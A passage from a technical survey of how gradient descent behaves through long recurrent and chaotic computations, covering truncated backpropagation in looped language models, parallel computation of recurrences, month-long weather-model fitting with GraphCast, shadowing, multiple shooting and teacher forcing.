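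The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network for puzzles, relied on this argument. In each pass it updated its state six times and backpropagated through only the last two updates. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, objected that the gradient calculation assumed the state had settled when it was still changing. The paper's smaller replacement, the Tiny Recursive Model, backpropagates through a complete cycle of seven updates. Trained on about 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and tested on about 423,000, it solved 87.4% of the test puzzles. With the one-step gradient it solved 56.5%, hardly more than the older model's 55.0%.

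The Tiny Recursive Model still backpropagates through only a small part of its computation. It runs two cycles without gradients before each cycle with them, and repeats this up to 16 times, with no gradient flowing between repetitions. Each repetition has its own loss, so training doesn't require a gradient across all of them. Supervising each repetition may matter more than the recursion. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an independent analysis of the older model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in which repeated supervision raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the recursion within each repetition added only about three points.

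Computing gradients through more of a long recurrent computation can also make training worse. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a looped model that computes gradients only for later loops, because gradients from early loops can add noise and make training unstable.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison for language models in *Truncate or Not?*, with nearly 600 training runs and models of 58 million to 919 million parameters. Cutting the gradient makes training more efficient if the number of loops is fixed in advance. According to the formula they fitted to the runs, it is better with eight loops to backpropagate through only two and use the saved computation for a larger model and more text, which reaches the same loss with 34% less computation.

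But if the designer can also choose the number of loops, it is better to run fewer and backpropagate through all of them. A backward pass through a loop takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so eight loops with two backward passes take the same computation as four loops with four. The four-loop version had the lower loss at all five model sizes, though the margin was small: 2.493 against 2.521 for the smallest model and 2.106 against 2.114 for the largest. The best looped design had two loops. It slightly beat an ordinary transformer while using 27% fewer parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, and 8% more computation. These results are for predicting text and may not carry over to puzzles that need many sequential steps.

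In *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?*, Merin (2026) measured the length of the part of the gradient that truncation leaves out, relative to the full gradient. The table covers three published language models and one that Merin converted from an ordinary transformer.

| Model | Loops run | Lost with one loop kept | Lost with two loops kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B | 32 | 90% | 80% |
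| Parcae-1.3B | 16 | 80% | 65% |
| SmolLM2, converted | 8 | 30% | 11% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 92% | 81% |

In Ouro, the gradient grows as it propagates backward through the loops, about fourfold across the last loop alone, so the early loops contribute most of it. In the other models it shrinks, although a single loop of Parcae-1.3B can stretch some directions by a factor of about 30. As with the layers of Pythia, the stretched directions evidently don't line up from one loop to the next.

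When Merin fine-tuned a smaller Parcae model for 600 steps, backpropagating through only one of 32 loops lost about 80% of the gradient but only 22% of the benefit of training the loop. This is probably because Adam rescales each parameter's update by its recent gradients, so a gradient that is too short but points roughly the right way works almost as well. The runs were short and started from trained models, so they are weak evidence about training from scratch. They also depended heavily on gradient clipping, which shortened the gradient on nearly every step when Merin backpropagated through all the loops.

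If memory is the only obstacle, there is no need to truncate the gradient. The overview *Looped Transformers* (2026) recommends considering activation checkpointing, which discards intermediate values and recomputes them during the backward pass. This takes extra computation but gives the full gradient.

### Stability and parallel computation

Stability also determines whether a computer can run a long recurrence quickly. The obvious way is one step at a time, which leaves most of a modern graphics processor idle. The alternative is to guess all T states at once and correct them together. For a system s(t) = f(s(t−1)) with a known starting state, one minimises

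M = ½ Σ |s(t) − f(s(t−1))|², summed over t = 1, …, T.

M is minimised over the states, with the parameters of f held fixed. It is zero only if every state follows from the previous one, so its only global minimum is the true trajectory.

Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, prove how the difficulty of this problem depends on the Lyapunov exponent λ. They measure difficulty by the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant μ, the largest number for which

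½|∇M|² ≥ μ(M − M*)

holds everywhere, where M* is the minimum. If μ is positive, the gradient can be small only where M is close to its minimum, which rules out local minima, saddles and high plateaus like that of the steep sigmoid. Combined with the descent inequality, it also gives a speed. With step size 1/L, where L bounds the curvature, each step of gradient descent removes at least a fraction μ/L of the remaining gap.

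The theorem assumes that the product of any k successive Jacobians stretches its most sensitive direction by between b·e^(λk) and a·e^(λk), for some constants a ≥ 1 and b ≤ 1. Then

(1/a)(e^λ − 1)/(e^(λT) − 1) ≤ √μ ≤ min(e^(−λ(T−1))/b, 1).

When a = b = 1 and T = 100, √μ is at most about 5 × 10^(−5) for λ = 0.1 (the unstable case) and at least 0.095 for λ = −0.1 (the stable case). For a linear system whose state is a single number, the condition number is then at least 400 million in the unstable case and at most about 400 in the stable case.

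The unstable problem is so flat because M measures only whether each state follows from the one before. If we change the first state of a chaotic system by a millionth and compute the rest correctly from there, the later states are soon completely wrong. But M is only about 10^(−12)/2, because only the first step has an error.

This theorem is about computing a trajectory in parallel, not fitting parameters. A stable network can have a well-conditioned M and still be impossible to train on a task that requires long memory, because its gradients vanish.

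In their experiments, Gonzalez and colleagues used the Gauss–Newton method, which replaces f with its tangent at the current guess, solves the resulting linear recurrence in parallel, and repeats. For a family of random recurrent networks run for 1,000 steps, the number of repetitions needed rose sharply as λ crossed zero. On a modern graphics processor, the parallel method was about ten times faster than running the steps in order for stable networks and about ten times slower for chaotic ones.

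A system can be unstable in places and still be easy to compute. A particle jittering between two wells separates from nearby particles as it crosses the ridge, but converges with them inside a well, where it spends most of its time. Its Lyapunov exponent was slightly negative, and the number of iterations grew more slowly than the length of the run.

For nine chaotic systems run over 30,000 steps, the method needed between 697 and 30,000 repetitions. The Lorenz equations needed as many repetitions as there were steps. The method was also applied to an observer for each system, which is a copy that receives measurements from the original and corrects itself towards it. The observers were stable, and the method needed between 2 and 14 repetitions for them.

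Other researchers have since used this approach to train a nonlinear recurrent language model with 7 billion parameters, keeping it stable by limiting the size of its weight matrices.

### The cost of stability

In a strongly stable system, the effect of a small change fades quickly. With λ = −0.1, it falls to about 0.005% of its original size after 100 steps. To keep a tenth of the effect for 1,000 steps, λ must be at least about −0.0023. Over that length, with a = 1, the theorem's lower bound on √μ is about 0.0026 at that λ, compared with 0.095 at λ = −0.1 and 1/T, or 0.001, at λ = 0. Long memory therefore makes the parallel computation harder, but near λ = 0 the bound falls in inverse proportion to the length rather than exponentially.

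Most useful long computations have to operate near this border, where gradients persist over many steps but the curse of memory makes the state sensitive to the parameters. The whole network doesn't have to be near it, because a diagonal recurrence can give some entries of the state long memories while others decay within a few steps.

A system can also store information while erasing small differences in its state, as the tanh unit with two resting values does. The unit's Lyapunov exponent is strongly negative, so it is easy to run in parallel, but its gradient vanishes, which makes it hard to train.

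Nobody knows how close large language models are to the border. Farid's measurements stop at 160 million parameters, and it remains open whether layers become more sensitive and less aligned in the same way in models with more than a billion. Another exponent would measure how quickly an early mistake grows during generation, when each word a model writes becomes part of its next input. According to Farid, nobody has measured this exponent for language models.

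## How has gradient descent been made to work through chaotic systems?

Gradient descent has worked through chaotic systems in several studies, even though a system like the atmosphere can't be redesigned to keep its gradients moderate. The researchers made the optimisation problem easier without removing the chaos, for example by lengthening the horizon in stages, cutting it into short pieces, or optimising a long-run average instead of a single trajectory.

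### Adjusting the start of a forecast

Weather services rely on gradients computed through a chaotic model. Every forecast needs a starting state for the whole atmosphere, but instruments measure only part of it. Variational data assimilation begins with an estimate of the starting state, runs the forecast model over a window of time, and compares the result with measurements from that window. It then carries the gradient of the mismatch back through the model and uses it to correct the estimate. The window lasts hours or at most days, so errors have little time to grow.

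Neural networks that forecast the weather are fast and differentiable, which makes much longer windows practical. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tried windows of up to 32 days with GraphCast, a network that takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast, so 32 days take 128 steps. They kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted only the two input states. ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a conventional forecast model, supplied both the unadjusted starting states and the target.

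A small change to the start can grow about as much over 128 steps of GraphCast as over 32 steps of the logistic map. When Vonich and Hakim added small random errors to GraphCast's input, the errors doubled about once a day, or once every four steps. At that rate, a small change can grow about 4 billion-fold over the 128 steps, which cover 32 days.

### Growing the window

In their earlier work, fitting the whole window at once had become difficult for windows longer than about five days. This time they began with a two-day window. After 100 updates with Adam, they extended the window to five days and continued from that solution, then extended it to eight days, and so on. Longer windows received fewer updates, and beyond 14 days they also reduced the step size. The full schedule takes 575 updates and about four hours on one graphics processor.

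The logistic map shows why it helps to fit a short stretch of the trajectory first. With x = sin²φ, each step doubles the angle φ, so it also doubles any error in the angle. Suppose the task is to find the starting angle from a record of the trajectory, and the first guess is wrong by 0.01 radians. After 20 steps the error is about 10,000 radians, or more than 3,000 humps of sin²φ, and the local slope doesn't indicate where the correct angle is. After five steps the error is only 0.32 radians, about a tenth of a hump, and gradient descent can correct it.

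Suppose the five-step fit reduces the error at the end of the window to 0.01. Extending the window by three steps raises the error to 0.08, which is still well inside the right hump. Gradient descent reduces it to 0.01 again, and the window can be extended again. The error in the starting angle shrinks eightfold each time. An extension of ten steps would be too long, because it would multiply the error by about a thousand and put the guess three humps away. In GraphCast, a small error also grows about eightfold in three days.

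The idea comes from variational data assimilation. Pires and colleagues described the problem and this remedy in 1996. Swanson and colleagues used growing windows in 1998, in a method they called quasi-static.

Longer windows also require more precise numbers. Single precision stores a number to about one part in 17 million, which is 24 doublings. If errors double once a day, rounding the starting state to single precision is enough to change the whole forecast after about 24 days. Vonich and Hakim found diminishing returns from single-precision windows longer than 14 days, so they used double precision, which allows 53 doublings, for the longest fits. For the Lorenz equations, double precision can follow the true trajectory only to about time 35, and reaching time 60 took an accuracy of about 10^(−32) per step, according to the Stochastic Lifestyle blog post *How chaotic is chaos?*.

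In *Degree-of-Freedom and Optimization-Dynamic Effects on the Observability of Kuramoto–Sivashinsky Systems*, Frank, Pughe-Sanford and Grauer (2025) reconstructed the starting state of a one-dimensional chaotic wave equation from a few sensor readings. They limited the time window to one Lyapunov time, 1/λ, during which small errors grow by a factor of about 2.7. A common practice for longer records is to divide them into windows of this length and use the end state of each window as the first guess for the starting state of the next.

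Even within such a short window, gradient descent often failed. Frank and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to vanishing gradients and saddle-like regions. They argue that with enough measurements (at least 17 for their smallest system), there are no false minima among the states the equation can produce in the long run. Their optimiser used the curvature to rescale each step and treated downward curvature as upward, which leads it away from saddles. Three times during each fit, they ran the estimated starting state forwards for a short time and used the result as the new estimate. The equation quickly damps fine ripples, so this removed features that a real state would not have.

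### Did the fits find better starting states?

Vonich and Hakim applied the 14-day version to 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020. At ten days, the adjusted starting conditions reduced the mean squared error by an average of 86%, leaving the typical error at a little over a third of its former size. The reductions ranged from 77% to 91%.

They also fitted 32-day windows for 61 of the starts. They measured skill as the correlation between the forecast and actual departures from normal in a standard map of the middle atmosphere. The correlation stayed above 0.6, a common threshold for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days, compared with the conventional limit of about two weeks. It remained statistically significant until day 33. An earlier estimate they cite suggests that even reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend skill in the middle latitudes only to about 15 days.

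The optimiser uses the weather of the following weeks to find the starting state, so these are not forecasts in the usual sense. The study shows that GraphCast can stay close to the real weather for about a month from some starting states, but it doesn't show how to find those states before that weather happens. The average correction looked physically plausible and amounted to a stronger overturning circulation in the tropics. But adding this average to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all the benefit came from details specific to each date.

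If the adjusted starting states were closer to the true state of the atmosphere, they should also improve other models' forecasts. Vonich and Hakim tried them in Pangu-Weather, a neural network with a different design. Its mean squared error fell by 21% at day four, when the improvement was largest, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the difference may be due to the transfer, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two input states and uses a finer grid. Their earlier study of a single heatwave had found comparable ten-day gains in the two models, but the larger sample did not.

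GraphCast may also be more predictable than the atmosphere. The usual argument for a two-week limit is that errors in small-scale motions grow very quickly and spread to larger scales. The version of GraphCast in this study has a grid spacing of one degree, about 110 km at the equator, and errors in it don't show this rapid early growth. Vonich and Hakim instead suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather, since GraphCast was following the real weather and not another run of GraphCast. This reasoning fails if the adjusted starting conditions mainly compensate for faults in GraphCast.

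In a second study from November 2026, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, the same two researchers looked into this possibility by keeping the starting state fixed and fitting a small correction to GraphCast's weights separately for each of 36 dates. A correction with about 90,000 parameters cut the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as adjusting the 10.8 million numbers in the starting state. Even a correction with 1,536 parameters cut it by 71%. Adjusting the starting state and the weights together was hardly better than adjusting either alone. A close fit therefore can't show whether the original error came from the starting state or the model.

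To separate errors in the starting state from errors in GraphCast, researchers adjusted both the starting state and the model's weights. They accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. If a correction helped only GraphCast, they applied it to GraphCast's weights instead.

| Reduction in typical error over ten days | Without the Pangu-Weather test | With the test |
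|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, adjusted start only | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather, adjusted start only | 14% | 21% |
| GraphCast, adjusted start and weights | not applicable | 75% |

In the test, the gap between the models fell from 64 percentage points (before rounding) to 10, and Pangu-Weather's forecasts improved, so much of the original gain was probably specific to GraphCast. The weight correction may also have overfitted the particular trajectory. Without the matching initial conditions, it improved GraphCast's forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse on the fifth.

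Vonich and Hakim now say they are uncertain whether their month-long fits are evidence that the atmosphere itself is predictable for longer. The result is much stronger evidence that gradient descent can optimise through a chaotic system, since it found close fits over a period in which small errors can double 32 times.

### When only the average matters

Many questions about chaotic systems concern average behaviour rather than a particular trajectory. An aircraft designer, for example, wants to reduce average drag, whatever each eddy does. Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, point out that a tiny disturbance can completely change the state of a turbulent flow at a given moment but leave its long-run statistics nearly the same. Their example is running the same simulation on a different number of processors.

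One might hope that the gradient of a long average would be well behaved too, but usually it isn't. For the logistic map, the average over T steps is

(1/T) Σ sin²(2^t φ), summed over t = 1, …, T,

where φ is the starting angle. For almost every start, this approaches 1/2 as T grows, so the long-run average doesn't depend on the start and has slope zero. But the slope of the average over T steps is

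(1/T) Σ 2^t sin(2^(t+1) φ).

At T = 20, the average typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.08, while its slope is typically about 43,000 in size. A longer run brings the average closer to 1/2 but makes the slope larger, because chaos multiplies the slope by 2^T and averaging divides it only by T. The slopes of the finite averages therefore do not converge to the slope of the long-run average.

The same happens to gradients with respect to parameters. Hickling, MacArt and colleagues (2025), in *OGF*, backpropagated through 50 time units of the Lorenz equations to find how the average squares of the three variables respond to a parameter. The Lyapunov exponent is about 0.93 per time unit, enough to multiply the gradient by about 10^20 over 50 units. To get the true response, they changed the parameter by 1 in each direction and averaged over 100,000 simulations of 1,000 time units each. The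 backpropagated gradient didn't stay close to this value for any useful length of time.

Lea and colleagues studied this problem in 2000 and found that finite differences (the change in the average divided by the change in the parameter) gave adequate results if the simulations were long enough. They also proposed averaging the backpropagated gradients of many short runs with different starting states. Short runs keep the gradients moderate, but they miss any effect that takes longer than the run to appear. Other researchers add artificial damping to the backward pass. This keeps the gradient bounded, but it is no longer the gradient of the original objective.

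### Shadowing

Shadowing methods change which trajectories one compares. Ordinary differentiation compares two runs with slightly different parameters and the same start, and in a chaotic system they soon separate. But there may be another run with the changed parameter that starts somewhere else and stays close to the original run throughout. Let v(t) be the difference between the states per unit of change in the parameter. In both comparisons,

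v(t) = J(t) v(t−1) + B(t),

where J(t) is the Jacobian of the step and B(t) is the direct effect of the parameter on it. Ordinary differentiation sets v(0) = 0.

For example, if a system doubles an angle at each step and then adds the parameter, J = 2 and B = 1. With v(0) = 0, the difference goes 1, 3, 7, 15 and passes a million after 20 steps, but with v(0) = −1 it stays at −1. Least squares shadowing is a way to find a comparison of this second kind by making the difference as small as possible over the whole run, so that one can calculate how the average changes without any exploding terms.

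The name comes from the shadowing lemma. Stochastic Lifestyle uses it to explain why an inaccurate simulation of the Lorenz equations still produces the butterfly shape. The simulated trajectory soon departs from the true one but stays close to another true trajectory with a slightly different start or parameters.

Least squares shadowing takes a lot of computation because it has to solve for the differences at all times together. According to Hickling and colleagues, a version that needs less computation still requires more as the number of positive Lyapunov exponents grows, which makes it hard to use on strongly turbulent flows.

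Hickling and colleagues do without backpropagation. Their method, online gradient flow, keeps a running finite-difference estimate of how the average responds to the parameters, and adjusts the parameters while the simulations continue. If the objective is the squared gap between an average F and a target F*, its slope is

2(F − F*) × (slope of F).

The method has to estimate both factors from noisy simulations. If both estimates came from the same simulation, their errors would be correlated and their product would be wrong on average, so it uses independent simulations for the two factors.

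The method recovered the correct parameters for the Lorenz equations, for the wave equation that Frank and colleagues studied, and for a turbulence simulation with up to 84 million variables, though the turbulence test adjusted only one parameter. It works well as a form of gradient descent, but it lacks backpropagation's efficiency when there are many parameters.

### Cooling a simulated climate in short segments

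Backpropagation can still help with averages if the windows are short. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) warmed the ocean surface by 4 °C in an atmospheric simulation and looked for a pattern of ocean cooling that would bring land temperatures back to normal. The pattern had five adjustable numbers, each setting the strength of the cooling in one band of latitude.

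The two-year simulation ran in eight-day segments. In each segment, 15 Adam updates adjusted the five numbers that set the cooling, using gradients averaged over three slightly different starting states. The simulation then ran through the segment with the chosen cooling, and the next segment began where it ended. No gradient passed from one segment to another. Land temperatures came close to the target after about ten weeks and stayed there, and the cooling removed about 92% of the warming over land.

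Dubey and colleagues also checked how long the gradients remained reliable. They compared the gradients with finite differences in 16 cases for each segment length. In a separate test, they compared the gradients from 12 different weather states with the mean gradient.

| Segment length | Correlation with finite differences | Median angle to finite-difference gradient | Typical angle between one weather state's gradient and the mean |
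|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.91 | 5.2° | 5.5° |
| 14 days | 0.87 | 7.6° | 9.0° |
| 28 days | 0.49 | 45° | 41° |

The median angles in the table are for the objective that matches the pattern of land temperature, and those for the land average were similar. When Dubey and colleagues calculated finite differences from amplitudes only 0.1 °C apart, weather noise gave 5 of 79 slopes the wrong sign, so they used much larger changes as their standard.

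The optimisation kept working with longer segments than these figures suggest. With 30-day segments, the noise in the gradient was larger than the signal in 20 of 24 segments, but the run still removed 95% of the warming. With 50-day segments, it removed 46%. One reason may be that a small step at an angle of 41° to the true gradient still achieves cos 41°, or about 75%, of the possible improvement. It may also have helped that the run had only five numbers to adjust and that the loss was shaped like a shallow bowl near its minimum.

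The problem was also fairly easy in other ways. Equal cooling in all five bands, with the same total effort, reduced the mean squared error in land temperature by a factor of 20.8, compared with 27.4 for the optimised pattern. Holding the optimised cooling constant over time worked about as well as varying it. When Dubey and colleagues divided the bands into 30 patches, the gradient took about as much computation as before, but the results were worse.

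As with Ant's short windows, the gradient leaves out effects that occur after the segment ends. That probably did little harm in this simulation, because the researchers prescribed the ocean's temperature and the atmosphere responds within weeks. A real ocean would respond over years, and eight-day segments would miss most of that response. Researchers in the ECCO project compute gradients through decades of simulated ocean, but their model is too coarse to contain eddies, so its gradients remain stable.

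### Multiple shooting

Multiple shooting also cuts a trajectory into segments, but it requires them to join up in the end. The optimiser treats the state at the start of each segment as an extra unknown. If S stands for running the simulator through one segment, the starting states s(j) have to satisfy

S(s(j)) = s(j+1)

at every boundary. The optimiser can begin with gaps at the boundaries and pay a penalty for them, which increases until the gaps close. Gradients pass through only one segment at a time. If one divides 20 steps of the logistic map into five segments, small changes typically grow 16-fold in each segment instead of a million-fold over the whole run.

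Storcks, Thuerey and Buck (2026), in *Per Astronomix ad Astra*, compared this with ordinary gradient descent on a simulated fluid in which two layers slide past each other and a small disturbance at the boundary rolls up into large waves. The task was to recover ten numbers describing the disturbance from the final velocities alone. Both methods used Adam, the same number of updates and the same 16 initial guesses.

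Ordinary gradient descent did better than multiple shooting when the simulation lasted about 730 steps. With about 2,200 steps it stalled, and multiple shooting with eight segments recovered the disturbance with about a tenth of the error. Storcks and colleagues attribute the failure to local minima. Exploding gradients can't explain it, because small changes grew only about 40-fold over the longer run. A wrong guess produces waves in the wrong places, and ordinary gradient descent can move only between trajectories that obey the equations, while multiple shooting can pass through physically impossible trajectories on the way to the right one.

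However, the intermediate results of multiple shooting are harder to interpret. At the end of the long runs, the mismatch with the final velocities was about a thousand times lower with multiple shooting, but its segments still didn't join exactly, so the error in the recovered disturbance is the fairer comparison. The method also adds about 1.8 million unknowns to the original ten, because it used seven intermediate states here, each with four values at 65,536 grid points.

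Multiple shooting also remains sensitive to small errors. When the system is chaotic, the gaps between segments have to close very precisely. The same is true of the parallel method that Gonzalez and colleagues analysed, which is similar to multiple shooting with single-step segments.

### Teacher forcing

If every state has been recorded, the optimiser doesn't need to search for the intermediate ones. Teacher forcing starts each segment from the recorded state instead of the model's own prediction. In its strictest form, every segment is one step long, so the gradient contains no product of Jacobians.

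This can turn a hopeless problem into a very easy one. Suppose someone has recorded a long trajectory of the map x → rx(1 − x) and wants to find r, whose true value is 4. If the model runs freely for 20 steps, the mismatch is an extremely rugged function of r. With teacher forcing, the loss is

Σ [x(t+1) − r x(t)(1 − x(t))]²,

where every x is a recorded value. As a function of r this is a parabola, and gradient descent finds the minimum easily.

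The same approach works on the Lorenz equations. Stochastic Lifestyle describes a method that estimates rates of change directly from closely spaced data and fits equations to them without simulating any trajectory. The method found the correct terms and their coefficients to within 0.03%. Errors of that size would still soon ruin a forecast of a particular trajectory, but the fitted equations could reproduce the system's general behaviour.

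Teacher forcing needs a record of the states, so it can't be used to find a controller when nobody has recorded the desired behaviour. It is also sensitive to errors in the record. If each recorded x contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the minimum of the parabola moves from r = 4 to about 3.84, however much data one collects, because the noise enters the model's input as well as its target. At r = 3.84 the map settles into a repeating cycle of three values, whereas at r = 4 it is chaotic. A model that predicts each next step reasonably well can therefore have completely wrong long-run behaviour.

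One-step training doesn't test how well a model continues from its own predictions. Training on longer segments does, but it also brings back larger gradients and a more rugged loss landscape. This trade-off may explain why Mikhaeil and colleagues got their best results when they reset their networks to the data at intervals close to the time a small error takes to double.
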